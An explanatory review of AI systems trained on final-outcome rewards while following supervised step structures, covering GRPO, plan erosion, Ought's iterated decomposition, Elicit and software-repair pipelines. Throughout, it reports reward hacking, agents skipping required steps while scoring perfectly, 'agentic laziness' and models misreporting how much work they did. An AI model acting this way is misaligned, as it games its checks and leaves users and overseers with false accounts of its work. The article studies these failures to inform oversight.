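# AI systems whose task structure is supervised and whose final results are graded

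## Supervising a task's structure while grading its result

Some AI systems work through a task in steps that a person or another model has written or approved, and are scored only on the final result. The steps let people follow and correct the work, and checking an answer usually takes less work than checking the reasoning behind it. But training on the final score changes the system, and the score doesn't measure the steps, so after training they may no longer serve the purpose they were approved for.

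Ought, a nonprofit research lab that worked on reasoning with language models, described how a person might use the medical literature to find out whether iron supplements would help or hurt them. The person clarifies the question, searches for candidate papers, and checks whether each one is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis, whether the population studied resembles the person asking, and whether the risk of bias is tolerable. They discard the papers that fail and synthesise the rest into an answer. If no papers remain, they relax the question and search again.

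A *decomposition* is a division of a task into smaller steps or subquestions whose results are then combined. It becomes the *approved structure* once a person or an overseeing model has written or accepted it. In a system built from language models, the *planner* is the model or role that writes the plan (here "search, screen, synthesise") and the *executor* is the model or role that carries it out. One model can do both jobs.

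*Process supervision* is feedback on the steps of a task, such as a reviewer marking the search terms as too narrow or an exclusion as unjustified. An *outcome reward* is a score for the final result alone, such as 1 if the answer agrees with a known one and 0 if it does not. Ought treats the two as ends of a spectrum, with most practical systems somewhere between. Approving a plan is not yet process supervision, because it only settles which steps should happen. Without feedback on the steps as the executor carried them out, an attempt that screened forty papers and one that screened none get the same score for the same answer.

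A model can reach the right answer through wrong steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained one language model to imitate worked solutions to school mathematics problems and another only on solutions that ended in the right number. The two models got the final answer wrong about equally often, 22.3% and 23.5% of the time. When the answer was correct, human raters found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the first model's solutions and 19.8% of the second's. The raters disagreed a good deal, and the plausible ranges (roughly 5 to 18% and 8 to 32%) overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Such a gap is easy to explain because, as *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out, an attempt with errors or spurious steps can still earn the reward if its answer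 happens to be right.

### Where the steps come from

In Ought's example, people wrote the steps. Hand-written structure is easy to inspect but tends to be generic. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) criticizes fixed workflows as generic, since they have to cover every edge case in advance.

A model can also propose the structure for a person to approve. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model can write a script that divides a task among many *subagents*, agents created to do one part each. The built-in research workflow, much like the iron example, searches from several angles, cross-checks the sources and writes a cited synthesis. The command-line version shows the user the planned phases, and the user can start the run, read or edit the script first, or refuse. Approval is a stronger check if the user reads the script, because the prompt lists only the phases. Non-interactive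 runs skip the prompt and follow the permission settings instead.

Training can also produce the steps without anyone writing them. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model trained by rewarding correct final answers "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself". A second reward, weighted equally, was for format, such as putting the reasoning in a marked place. The model's responses grew longer and came to include checking and reconsideration that no person had specified. Training can produce the division of labour too. An *orchestrator* is a planner that also creates other agents, assigns them work and combines their results. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, divides what an orchestrator might learn into five decisions: when to create an agent, whom to give the work, how to communicate, how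 to combine the results and when to stop. Among the works in that survey, Zhang found no explicit method for training the decision to stop. A person can inspect learned structure only after training has produced it.

### What holds a system to them

The loosest method is to put the plan in the prompt as advice, which the model can depart from. Models do this often enough that Anthropic has a name for one kind of departure, "agentic laziness". An agent declares a long task finished after partial progress, for instance after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. Anthropic associates this failure with planning and executing a long task in a single context window, the text that a model can work with at once.

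A designer can instead add a reward term for following the plan. This term acts only during training, and it discourages departures from the plan but doesn't prevent them. Reward terms can also interfere with each other. *PilotRL* (2025), which trains one model both to plan and to execute, reports worse results from applying all its planning and execution rewards at once than from introducing them in stages.

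Program code is the strictest method. Claude Code's workflow scripts contain the loops and branches themselves, so the order of work does not depend on a model remembering it. Its hooks, which are commands that run at fixed points in a session, serve a similar purpose for single actions. Anthropic recommends them for things that must always happen and shouldn't be left to the model's choice. However, on most events, if a hook crashes with an unexpected error, the action still proceeds. A script can also guarantee that a screening agent is called for every paper, but how well the agent screens still depends on a model, which training can change.

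### How a final score reaches the steps

In reinforcement learning from an outcome reward, the system attempts a task several times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ, and a checker scores each result. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the text and actions of high-scoring attempts more likely and those of low-scoring attempts less likely. Designers can also train only part of a system. A model whose weights stay fixed while another part is trained is called a *frozen model*.

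Many of the systems at issue use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares an attempt with other attempts at the same task. For a group of $G$ attempts with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Training makes an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. With an outcome reward, every token (word or word fragment) in the attempt gets the same advantage, from the search terms to the last sentence of the answer. This version of GRPO therefore does no *credit assignment*, which means working out how much each step contributed to the score. DeepSeekMath also tested a process-supervised version, in which a second model scores each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores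 from that point on. This version did better than the outcome version on the paper's two mathematics benchmarks.

Suppose the approved plan is to search, screen and then synthesise, and the model makes four attempts at the iron question. Two follow the plan, and one of them gets the answer right. The other two skip screening and write the answer straight from the search results, and both get it right. The third and fourth columns below show how GRPO treats these attempts. The last two columns are for a variation described later.

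| Attempt | Screening | Score | Advantage | Score when screening matters | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | done | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | done | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | skipped | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | skipped | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean score is 0.75. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the standard deviation of right-or-wrong scores with $k$ correct out of $G$ as $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which here is $\sqrt{3}/4$, or about 0.433. (Dividing by $G-1$ in the variance gives 0.5, and advantages of +0.5 and −1.5, with the same signs.) The attempts that screened average −0.58 and the attempts that skipped average +0.58, so training reinforces skipping, although skipping itself earned no reward. Attempt 2 may well have gone wrong in the synthesis, but its screening is penalized too.

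The average advantage of the plan-following attempts minus that of the skipping attempts equals the difference between their success rates, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here that is (0.5 − 1)/0.433, or about −1.15. Training therefore reinforces whichever approach succeeds more often. In a single group of four the difference may be luck, but over thousands of groups the luck mostly averages out and any real difference remains.

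In the variation, the search returns several badly designed studies, and any answer resting on them is wrong. The two attempts that skip screening now fail, and the other two keep their scores. The average advantages swap, to +0.58 for screening and −0.58 for skipping it. (If both screened attempts had succeeded, the advantages would be +1, +1, −1 and −1.) The reward rule is the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether a right answer depends on screening.

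### When the pressure reverses and when it vanishes

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied small language models in a puzzle world with a calculable best action. The models learned from 9 million games that a key usually opens a chest, but that the lock has occasionally changed, and then only another tool, such as a hammer, works. If the lock changes 5% of the time, it is better to try the key again after one failure and switch tools after two. Training on the outcome moved the models toward the better choice in both cases, lowering their preference for the hammer from 22% to 10% after one failure and raising it from 56% to 77% after two.

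The reversal did not always happen in the same experiments. When the timely switch had appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions in the games, none of 90 training runs learned it, and training reduced its already small probability by a quarter to a half. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs did learn it in the 1-in-232 case. If this carries over to larger agents, which is a guess from toy models, a step that training has nearly eliminated may not return with the same amount of training when tasks start to require it, because there would be too few successful examples to reinforce.

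Tasks also differ in how much a final score reveals about the steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded models only for their overall verdict on someone else's solution, and found that they also got better at locating the first faulty step. This is evidence that outcome training doesn't always weaken the steps, and can strengthen one that the result depends on. But the gains were smaller and more uneven for agent tasks than for mathematics. The paper attributes this to the fact that judging a mathematical answer typically means checking each line, whereas an agent can leave something out or gather too little evidence without taking a visibly wrong step. An agent that skips screening fails in this way.

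*Conflict* between a reward and a rule can mean something stronger than the pressure in the four-attempt example. For a conflict, *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) requires that an agent can complete the task within the rules, but that the best reward available within them is strictly lower than the best available outside them. The iron example doesn't meet this definition, because a screened attempt can also score 1. Screened attempts do so less reliably, though, which is enough to create the pressure under GRPO.

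If all the attempts in a group get the same score, there is no update because there is nothing to compare. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained one model against several kinds of checker while tracking an exact measure of the process. Under the outcome-only checker, every attempt soon reached the right decision, and 137 of 150 training steps carried no signal. The process measure fell from 0.731 to 0.714, which is within the reported uncertainty of ±0.024. Training on the exact process measure raised it to 0.871. An outcome reward that a system already satisfies seems to do little to improve or worsen the steps the system takes.

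GRPO's original formula also divides each attempt's update by its number of tokens, so short correct attempts get larger updates, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) observes. A correct attempt half as long gets twice the weight per token. Skipping a step usually shortens an attempt, so this adds to the incentive to skip. The same division also reduces the penalty on long wrong attempts such as attempt 2. *VeriGraph* (2026) reports the opposite bias. In its experiments, longer correct attempts received more total update, and training could favour verbose and redundant work. The direction of the bias probably depends on how the training code averages over tokens.

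A reward for following the plan can remove the pressure to guess. If completed screening earns an extra 0.5 points, the original four attempts score 1.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, so both ways of working average 1. To favour screening, the bonus must exceed 0.5, the gap in success rates. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a general condition under which such step rewards don't harm the outcome. Roughly, the actions that the step rewards rank highest must also be among the best for the final result. A designer who wants screening done even where guessing scores better deliberately breaks that condition and gets fewer correct answers. Anything the checker accepts as screening also earns the bonus, which encourages *reward hacking*, earning a high score without doing what the designers meant the score to measure.

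### Three forms of erosion

*Erosion* is a change during training after which approved steps no longer happen, no longer affect the result, or no longer mean what the approver took them to mean. Detecting each form requires a different observation, made both before and after training because the system may have had the fault from the start.

A log of the system's actions shows which steps it skipped. Comparing the log with the plan measures *plan adherence*, the degree to which the actions carry out the planned steps, in order where order matters. *From Plan to Action* (2026) does this for coding agents by sorting their actions into phases such as patching and validation. An agent can reach a correct result without following the plan. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had earned a perfect score on a benchmark that checks the final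 state of a database and the agent's final communication. In 48 of them, the agent had broken at least one required procedure, for example by adding up prices in prose instead of using the required calculator tool. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success". The 58 runs show that the model skipped steps but not why, because they come from a finished model with no earlier version for comparison.

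A system can also keep logging a step that no longer affects its answer. For example, it might screen forty papers, list the six that pass, and then write the same answer it would have written without the list. *Plan Before Search* (2026) describes a small model that ended up in roughly this state. Its outputs kept the required format, but its reasoning had no connection to the subquestions it had planned. Detecting this requires an intervention, such as replacing the list of six papers with a different list, running the synthesis again and checking whether the answer changes. The test needs questions where screening should affect the answer, because on an easy question both lists may support the same answer.

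A change in a step's meaning is harder to catch, because the step still happens and still affects the result. Suppose the screening model learns to pass papers that agree with the most likely answer, whatever their design. Swapping its list would still change the answer, and the log would show nothing wrong, but the model would no longer be screening papers by their design. Ought warns that end-to-end training on a global score "messes with the meaning of the components", and gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program. One of MuZero's networks looks like a model of how the game unfolds, but joint training requires only that the networks, chained together, predict good moves. Evaluators can find such a change by testing the component by itself against its description, for instance by giving the screener papers that experts have already sorted.

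It also helps to vary the supposed reason for a step independently of any incidental cues. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that trained agents can learn to choose a tool because of a superficial cue in the prompt, whether or not the task calls for it. The habit largely disappeared when the cue and the task occurred together less than about 80% of the time in training. Rewarding agents for using the tool only when another language model judged it necessary removed the habit without reducing task performance.

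## Ought's question-answering programs: steps written by people, answers checked against known ones

Ought's developers wrote the steps of their programs by hand and left the language models inside them unchanged. A score could lead to a change in a program only if a developer read the score and edited the program. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, who later co-founded the company Elicit, gave the reasons for this approach in a 2022 post for Ought.

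People can trust a method because it has worked on very similar tasks, or because they understand what each part does and how the parts combine. Engineers had no earlier flights of the James Webb Space Telescope to go by, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Stuhlmüller and Byun think many important questions also lack past results to rely on. For example, data on the effects of a vaccine or a policy over several decades is expensive or impossible to collect, so nobody can train a system on it. They propose dividing a long task into short ones that make sense independently, because people can demonstrate and correct those.

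They also worry that a capable system trained to score well on a measure will eventually game it by whatever means is easiest, which could include tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions.

### Letting outcomes settle a few choices

Stuhlmüller and Byun give examples of designs that mix the two kinds of supervision. A search engine could rate a page's trustworthiness using the answers to subquestions, such as whether its author is an expert, with a separately trained network answering each one. Users' ratings would set only the few parameters that determine how much each answer counts. The ratings can't change what the expertise question means, because they don't affect the network that answers it. But if users like pages by amateurs just as much, the ratings could push the weight of that answer toward zero, and the engine would still compute it with no effect on the ranking. A developer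 could notice this fairly easily because there are so few parameters to check.

WebGPT, which OpenAI built in 2021 to answer questions by browsing the web, relies more on outcomes. Stuhlmüller and Byun describe a system that keeps separate stages for searching, extracting and summarising, but learns whatever queries lead to highly rated final answers instead of imitating people's queries. This description fits some versions of WebGPT better than others. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) reports that WebGPT's developers compared imitation, reinforcement learning and rejection sampling, in which a system produces several answers and a learned model of human ratings picks one. Imitation combined with rejection sampling worked best. In that version, the model learned to browse by imitating people, and the ratings were used only to choose among finished attempts.

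The last example is a business adviser. It would imitate decisions that a human supervisor approves in advance, and would use a black-box predictor of long-term results to choose between actions that look about equally good to the supervisor. If four actions tie, the predictor contributes at most two bits (log₂ 4) to that decision, and it can't introduce an action that people would reject. But if the predictor keeps picking actions with a feature the supervisor overlooks, such as a hidden cost to customers, it could change a firm's conduct over many decisions while each choice looked fine.

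In all these designs people fix the overall division of labour. Wu and colleagues had done the same in 2021 for summarising books. As Reppert and colleagues describe it, a model summarised small sections, then summarised the summaries, until one summary covered the whole text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 to do this by imitation and with a reward model, a second model that predicts human judgements. Dividing the task this way makes feedback practical, because a person can compare a short summary with a short text without reading the book. But someone who checks a high-level summary only against the summaries below it won't notice what those left out.

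### The pull toward end-to-end training

Ought's warning that end-to-end training changes what components mean starts from the claim that a designer could almost always raise any single metric this way. An inequality makes the reasoning clearer. Let $\Theta$ be all possible settings of a system's weights, and $\Theta_m$ the settings at which every component still does its described job. Then for any metric $J$,

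$$\max_{\theta \in \Theta} J(\theta) \;\ge\; \max_{\theta \in \Theta_m} J(\theta),$$

because the search on the left includes every setting on the right. If the left side is strictly larger, a system that reaches the higher score must have at least one component that has stopped doing its job.

The inequality does not determine the size of the gap. If good answers depend on every component doing its job, the two sides may be equal, in which case the best score can be reached without any loss of meaning. The inequality also applies only to the metric used in training, so the unconstrained system may do worse on unfamiliar questions. Experiments on neural module networks and on a system called ReMA have tested whether components stop doing their assigned jobs in practice.

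Stuhlmüller and Byun call outcome-based optimisation an "attractor", a state that systems tend toward and have trouble leaving. Computer vision and language processing both started with structured systems, which end-to-end training later replaced.

Stuhlmüller and Byun suggest that process-based systems could be an attractor as well. Suppose one part of an advanced system proposes adjusting some weights to improve overall results. Another part rejects the proposal because a component would no longer have a role that makes sense independently of the global objective. The system would thus keep itself modular. They concede that this pull is much weaker than the one toward outcomes. It works only within individual systems, and it needs a fairly sharp distinction between components that have a clear role and components that don't. They would still be fairly satisfied if most systems were largely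 process-based, with small amounts of outcome optimisation, by the time AI transforms society.

A reader commenting on Ought's post asked why anyone maintaining such a system would build in that reviewer while under strong pressure to improve the overall metric. The post has no good answer. The reviewer protects the structure only after somebody has decided to protect it, and the argument was supposed to explain why they would. The comments also suggest that modular systems might survive because of cost. A robot arm could combine a general vision network with a general action network, and many products could share the expense of training each one. That would keep the parts separate, but it wouldn't make the inside of either network easier to understand.

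Another commenter doubted that process-based systems are easier to reason about once they become complex. Someone who knows what a machine-learning system was optimised for, and in what environment, may predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of hand-written lines. On this view, people should use their limited supervision to specify the outcome better. The argument is reasonable for tasks whose outcome can be specified and measured. It is weaker for forecasts over several decades, because the outcome comes too late to train on, however carefully it is specified. Predictions of the system's failures also become less reliable when its environment changes.

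### Iterated decomposition

Reppert and colleagues, all at Ought, put the approach to work in Elicit, then Ought's research assistant for finding and reading scientific papers. In their method, *iterated decomposition*, a developer works through a loop:

1. Write a minimal decomposition, such as finding the most relevant passage in a paper and then answering from it.
2. Run the program on test papers that have gold-standard answers, meaning answers that people have already worked out.
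3. Score the results, by hand or with a language model.
4. Inspect the intermediate inputs and outputs of the failures to find the step that went wrong.
5. Improve that step by splitting it further, giving it more context or changing its prompt, then return to step 2.

The loop ends when the program is good enough or the time and computing budget run out. For the tasks on medical trials, two hired workers each wrote their own answer to every question, and an Ought employee decided the final version, often after substantial changes.

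Finding the faulty step takes a lot of work when one answer involves hundreds or thousands of model calls. Ought therefore built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), which records the function calls in a Python program along with their prompts, inputs and outputs. A developer can view the calls as a tree, list all calls to one function side by side, and see which parts of a prompt the program filled in.

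Reppert and colleagues classify the many kinds of "process supervision" in an appendix. Processes differ in how the steps connect causally, what the steps do, who designs them, and whether the aim is better performance, an ideal form of reasoning or easier supervision. Supervision differs in who does it, whether the supervisor knows the correct answer, and its purpose, which can be to repair the decomposition, correct errors during a run, decide whether to trust an answer, or train the model. In Ought's case studies, developers designed the steps, occasionally leaving choices to the model, and checked the steps to repair the decomposition.

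The developers also always had the correct answer. Stuhlmüller and Byun had recommended process supervision largely for tasks where nobody knows the correct answer, so the case studies test the method under easier conditions than those that motivated it.

The appendix explains when an answer causally depends on the written reasoning, which matters for detecting erosion. When a model writes out its reasoning and then its answer, an observer can't tell whether the answer depended on the reasoning. If a program instead passes the reasoning to a separate call that has no other information for solving the task, the answer has to come through the reasoning. This is no longer guaranteed if the later call can get the answer another way, as happened in Ought's own placebo program.

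### The placebo program

The task was to determine whether a randomised trial used a placebo and, if so, to describe it. The baseline was Elicit's existing method, in which a ranking model picked the most relevant paragraph and text-davinci-002, an OpenAI language model from 2022, answered from it. It classified 71% of 48 trials correctly and described the placebo adequately in 25% of 20 trials.

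The developers first looked at the 14 trials that the baseline had misclassified. All 14 had a placebo, and each time the ranking model had missed the clearest passage about it. For 10 of them, the model had found no evidence of a placebo.

The developers then wrote a decomposition based on how they read such papers themselves. One branch identifies the trial's arms (the groups that receive different treatments), describes each arm, and checks whether any looks like a placebo. It then checks whether participants could tell which arm they were in, since a placebo is ineffective as a control if participants can recognise it. A separate branch checks whether each paragraph indicates a placebo and combines the answers. A final rule merges the results of the two branches.

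Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%, but the traces showed that almost all of the gain came from the paragraph branch. Whenever the other branch found an arm that looked like a placebo, it also concluded that participants might recognise it, so it returned "unclear". In one example from Reppert and colleagues, a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin used a placebo bottled and labelled identically to the drug, yet the model answered that participants could tell the arms apart. The program still got the right answer from the paragraph branch.

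So the branch modelled on the developers' reading of trial arms ran every time and contributed almost nothing. The effect resembles the form of erosion in which a system keeps performing a step that no longer affects the answer, although here the step never had much effect and no training was involved. The branch remains in the final program. It lowered the score so little that nobody looking at the score had a reason to repair or remove it, and a developer who saw only the 98% would probably have credited the whole design.

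A much simpler keyword program also did nearly as well. It answers "placebo" if the paper contains words like "placebo" and none like "open-label", and "no placebo" otherwise. It classified 94% of the trials correctly, two fewer trials than the full decomposition, so the classification result is weak evidence for decomposition. The description task is a better test, because the keyword program described only 10% of the placebos adequately.

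The next revision dealt with those descriptions. The baseline had failed on 15 of them, 14 because it had already classified the trial as having no placebo and so never attempted a description. The developers also noticed that the relevant details are often scattered through a paper. They reused a procedure from the arms branch, in which a model compares paragraphs in pairs to find the most relevant ones and then answers from several of them together. Accuracy rose from 25% (5 trials) to 65% (13 trials).

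Putting as much of the paper as possible into a single prompt gave 30%. The model could handle only 4,096 tokens, including its answer, and Reppert and colleagues say their decompositions helped mostly by making better use of long texts. Current models can read an entire paper at once, so the advantage over a single prompt may be much smaller.

The developers also may not have held out the test set strictly. The 14 and 15 errors in the diagnoses exactly match the test-set percentages. The developers may have counted these errors afterwards for the write-up, and they say the idea for the two branches came from a separate validation set. But if they looked at the test errors while revising, the final scores are somewhat too favourable.

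### Adherence and questions about language research

The same baseline got 53% on reporting how well participants in each arm of a trial adhered to the treatment. In 51 of its 64 errors, it wrongly answered that the paper didn't mention adherence. The ranking model caused all 51 of these errors.

The developers replaced the ranking model with a calculation. For each paragraph, they measured how readily text-davinci-002 would reply "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". If the tokens of that sentence are $x_1, \dots, x_t$, the paragraph's score is

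$$s = \exp\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right),$$

the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens. A low score means that the model finds the denial implausible, so the paragraph probably contains something relevant. The program keeps all paragraphs that score below a threshold. The share of relevant paragraphs it found rose from 9% to 76%, and accuracy on adherence rose to 61%.

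Further inspection showed that the answers often lacked the expected detail. For example, they would describe compliance as good without giving the figures. Adding examples of experts' answers to the prompt brought accuracy to 70%.

To test this program in another field, the developers applied it to 100 questions from QASPER, a collection of questions that language-processing researchers asked about papers in their field. The examples in the prompt also came from QASPER. The program got 69% right, against 38% for the baseline.

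| Task | Test items | Baseline | Final program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo: was there one? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Placebo: description | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Trials named in a paper | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Trial arms | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Adherence | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| QASPER questions | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The improvements in adherence are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006), although that calculation overstates the certainty because it treats arms from the same paper as independent. The developers compared seven versions on the adherence test set, so luck tends to inflate the best version's score. This probably explains little of the gain, because the same version also did best at naming the trials and the arms, and on QASPER.

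Outside the placebo task, the best program had the same two steps as the baseline, selecting text and then answering from it, and the gains came from doing each step better. Extra steps mostly didn't help, which is a little surprising for a method named after decomposition. Accuracy on adherence fell from 61% to 54% when the developers added a step that reconsidered all the selected paragraphs together. It also fell to 54% when they added a step that filled in missing context from earlier paragraphs. These results support finding and fixing the weak step more than having many steps.

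### Outcome pressure through a developer

No model weights changed in the final programs, but results still shaped them, because the developers tried alternatives and kept the ones that gave more correct answers. Reinforcement learning also selects by results, and some of the differences between it and this process come from having a person make each change.

A developer can find which step caused an error, which a final score doesn't show. When the baseline wrongly reported that adherence wasn't mentioned, the developers traced every such error to the choice of paragraph and changed only that step. The outcome version of GRPO would have penalised the paragraph selection and the answer equally.

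A developer can also reject a change that raises the score. Reppert and colleagues fine-tuned small models to select relevant passages, which raised selection accuracy on adherence from 72% to 94%. They still preferred other methods, partly because fine-tuning needs labelled data and partly because they found the result less interpretable. An outcome reward does not measure interpretability. They gave up little accuracy, however, because the calculation with text-davinci-002 was competitive with the fine-tuned models. The example therefore doesn't show what they would have chosen if the more interpretable method had been 20 points worse.

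The number of attempts probably matters too. A person testing a few dozen edits is much less likely to find a strange way of scoring well by chance than a training run making thousands of updates.

But a developer can understand an edit without understanding why it works. Ought's developers found that plain instructions did worse than prompts presenting the task as an extract from a textbook that didn't exist. Anyone can read such a prompt, but the reason it works is less clear. The developers theorized that it helped because textbook answers seldom go beyond the text supplied, which may not be the real reason. The useless branch in the placebo program also shows that people can write a sensible step, check the results and keep the step even though it does almost nothing.

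Checks need to be stricter when used as a training signal. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, a podcast interview from June 2026, Stuhlmüller said that spot checks can be enough to find faults in an already trained model, but not to serve as a reward, because training will "optimize pretty hard" against it. For instance, a check for contradictions in a company's strategy could help a reviewer who also reads the strategy. If that check were the reward, a model could satisfy it with a strategy that has very little content.

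Byun said in the same interview that checking every step of a long trace in order had proved inefficient. Byun now favours independent tests, such as changing an input to see how much the conclusion shifts. Such a test on the placebo program would have revealed the idle branch without anyone reading the program's traces.

Reppert and colleagues expected that language models would eventually write the decompositions, diagnose the errors and revise the programs themselves. If that happens, a person's reading speed will no longer limit the number of revisions. A person could still refuse changes, but without having followed each one.

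### Elicit after Ought

Elicit, which became a separate company, still described its product in October 2023 as "built using process supervision". Its tool for systematic literature reviews followed a fixed sequence of searching, summarising, screening, extracting data and writing. Developers also continued to check results against known answers. In a March 2025 evaluation, a language model compared extracted data with both a gold-standard answer and the text of the paper, and Elicit reported 94% accuracy. By May 2026, according to Elicit, the review tool recorded reasons and supporting quotations for its screening decisions, so a reviewer could check a single exclusion without repeating the search.

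The larger change was that the system, rather than people, began writing the steps. Byun said work on a more flexible system started around March or April 2025, because a fixed sequence wasted much of what newer models could do. That December, Elicit (2025) released the resulting research agent, which turns a user's request into a "systematic program" and then executes it.

A summary of a 2026 conference talk by Anthropic (2026) outlines the design. One component writes a plan in a restricted programming language, another interprets the plan, and a set of models carries out the individual tasks. AI Learning's *Trustworthy Agentic Workflows with a Custom DSL*, a third-party write-up of the talk, gives more detail. It calls the language AshPL and describes it as a subset of Python without unbounded loops, so every program ends and a reader can see its possible steps before it runs. The planner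 has to redraft any invalid program. The interpreter makes no judgements of its own, logs every action, and reuses stored results for steps whose inputs haven't changed. Reusing results would have been useful in iterated decomposition, because steps that don't depend on a developer's revision would keep their old results, and random variation in them couldn't be mistaken for an effect of the revision.

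Stuhlmüller explained the need for this with an informal test. Elicit's staff asked several research agents, including Claude and ChatGPT, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, then asked how many they had actually analysed. By Stuhlmüller's account, models replied that they hadn't done all 100. This is a competitor's anecdote and gives no counts, but Anthropic has described the same failure, "agentic laziness", in its own models. Stuhlmüller blamed training on outputs, since a reader who saw only the finished analysis wouldn't have noticed that papers were missing. In Elicit's design, the interpreter goes through the list, so the number of papers analysed doesn't depend on whether a model keeps going.

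People have a smaller role in approving the steps than they did at Ought, where a developer wrote every step and tested it on many papers. At Elicit, a model now writes a new program for each request. The program is readable, but Elicit's launch post mentions no point at which the user approves it. The post mentions only clarifying questions before the work starts and a view of the process while it runs. Elicit's developers decide what the language allows, and the planner determines what each program does within those limits.

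The result resembles another mixed design that Stuhlmüller and Byun described in the 2022 post and took from the researcher Eric Drexler. In that design, AI services have clearly defined roles and each is trained on outcomes. Elicit still fine-tunes some models, mainly to make large jobs cheaper, but it gets most of its reasoning ability from other companies' models, whose training it doesn't control.

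Process supervision is now one of several techniques at the company. Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an excerpt from an investor update, lists it with decomposition, consistency checks and explicit models of causes as ways to turn tasks that are hard to verify into easier ones. The company has also started to grade reasoning directly. Its BioDecisionBench tests advice on drug development by the considerations it covers. Elicit reports 76.7% coverage for its agent and 68.8% for Claude Opus 5 Max on this benchmark, which it designed. Coverage shows whether the advice mentions a consideration, which is easier to establish than whether the consideration influenced the recommendation.

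## Software repair pipelines and searched workflows: who should design the steps

Researchers on automatic software repair have also argued over fixed sequences of steps like the one Elicit gave up. They have better data, because tests make the final result of every repair easy to score. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, a system receives a software project and a report of a problem in it, called an issue, and writes a patch. The patch counts as correct if it passes tests that the system hasn't seen. People can design the steps between the issue and the patch, a search program can find them, or an agent can choose them as it works.

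### A fixed pipeline that competed with free agents

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, wrote the steps into a fixed program:

1. Locate. A model sees a tree of the project's file names and lists the files most likely to need changes, and a text-similarity search adds others. The model then narrows these down to classes and functions by reading their declarations, and to specific places to edit by reading the code.
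2. Repair. The model writes several candidate patches for those places.
3. Validate. The model writes tests that should reproduce the bug, and the program runs them on the original code to see whether they do. It then uses the best of these tests and the project's existing tests to rank the candidates, and submits the top one.

In Agentless, the model's output never determines which step comes next. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-issue subset of SWE-bench, Agentless fixed 96 issues (32%) at about $0.70 per issue. No open-source agent did better at the time.

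Xia and colleagues blamed the free agents' difficulties on the models of 2024. Agents misused tools that needed precise input. They could take 30 or 40 turns on one issue with few checks on whether an action made sense, and with so many turns, a developer had trouble finding where an attempt went wrong. They were also bad at discarding misleading feedback, so one mistake could spoil everything after it. The pipeline avoids much of this by giving the model a narrow question at each step. It also limits the number of model calls, while an agent's context keeps growing. According to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), Agentless fixed more issues than the agent-based system MASAI at roughly a third of the cost, under the same settings.

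*PatchPilot* (2025) points out a drawback of Agentless's fixed workflow: if every candidate fails validation, it can't go back and reconsider where the bug is. A designer can add a loop for that case, but has to think of it in advance.

### Kimi-Dev: training on the pipeline, then removing it

A pipeline also makes training easier, because each step is a single response that can have its own score. A free agent takes dozens of turns and gets one test result for all of them. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a simplified Agentless for this reason and applies reinforcement learning only to writing the patch.

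In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the pipeline's steps and then let it work without the pipeline. They started with a 72-billion-parameter model and continued its pretraining on about 150 billion tokens, a third of them real patches recast in Agentless's format. They then trained it to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on locating bugs and editing code. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train only the editing, since the model already located bugs well.

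The reward was 0 or 1, with no credit for format or process. The model earned 1 as a bug fixer if its patch passed all the tests, and as a test writer if its test failed on the broken code and passed once the correct patch was applied. Yang and colleagues occasionally saw tests that met this condition without properly covering the bug. The reward did not cover the locating step, but the same weights perform it, so training on edits could still have changed it.

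To solve an issue, the finished pipeline generates 40 patches and 40 test files. Suppose that, before any patch, test file $j$ has $F_j$ failing and $P_j$ passing checks. With patch $i$ applied, $a_{ij}$ of the failing checks now pass and $b_{ij}$ of the passing ones still do. The pipeline submits the patch with the highest

$$S_i = \frac{\sum_j a_{ij}}{\sum_j F_j} + \frac{\sum_j b_{ij}}{\sum_j P_j}.$$

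The first term rewards fixing the bug and the second rewards not breaking anything else. With this scoring, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked issues, rose from 48.0% with one patch and one test to 60.4% with 40 of each. Three patches and three tests did better than a majority vote among 40 patches. The validation step therefore still helped after outcome training, and someone who had approved it for that reason would have been right.

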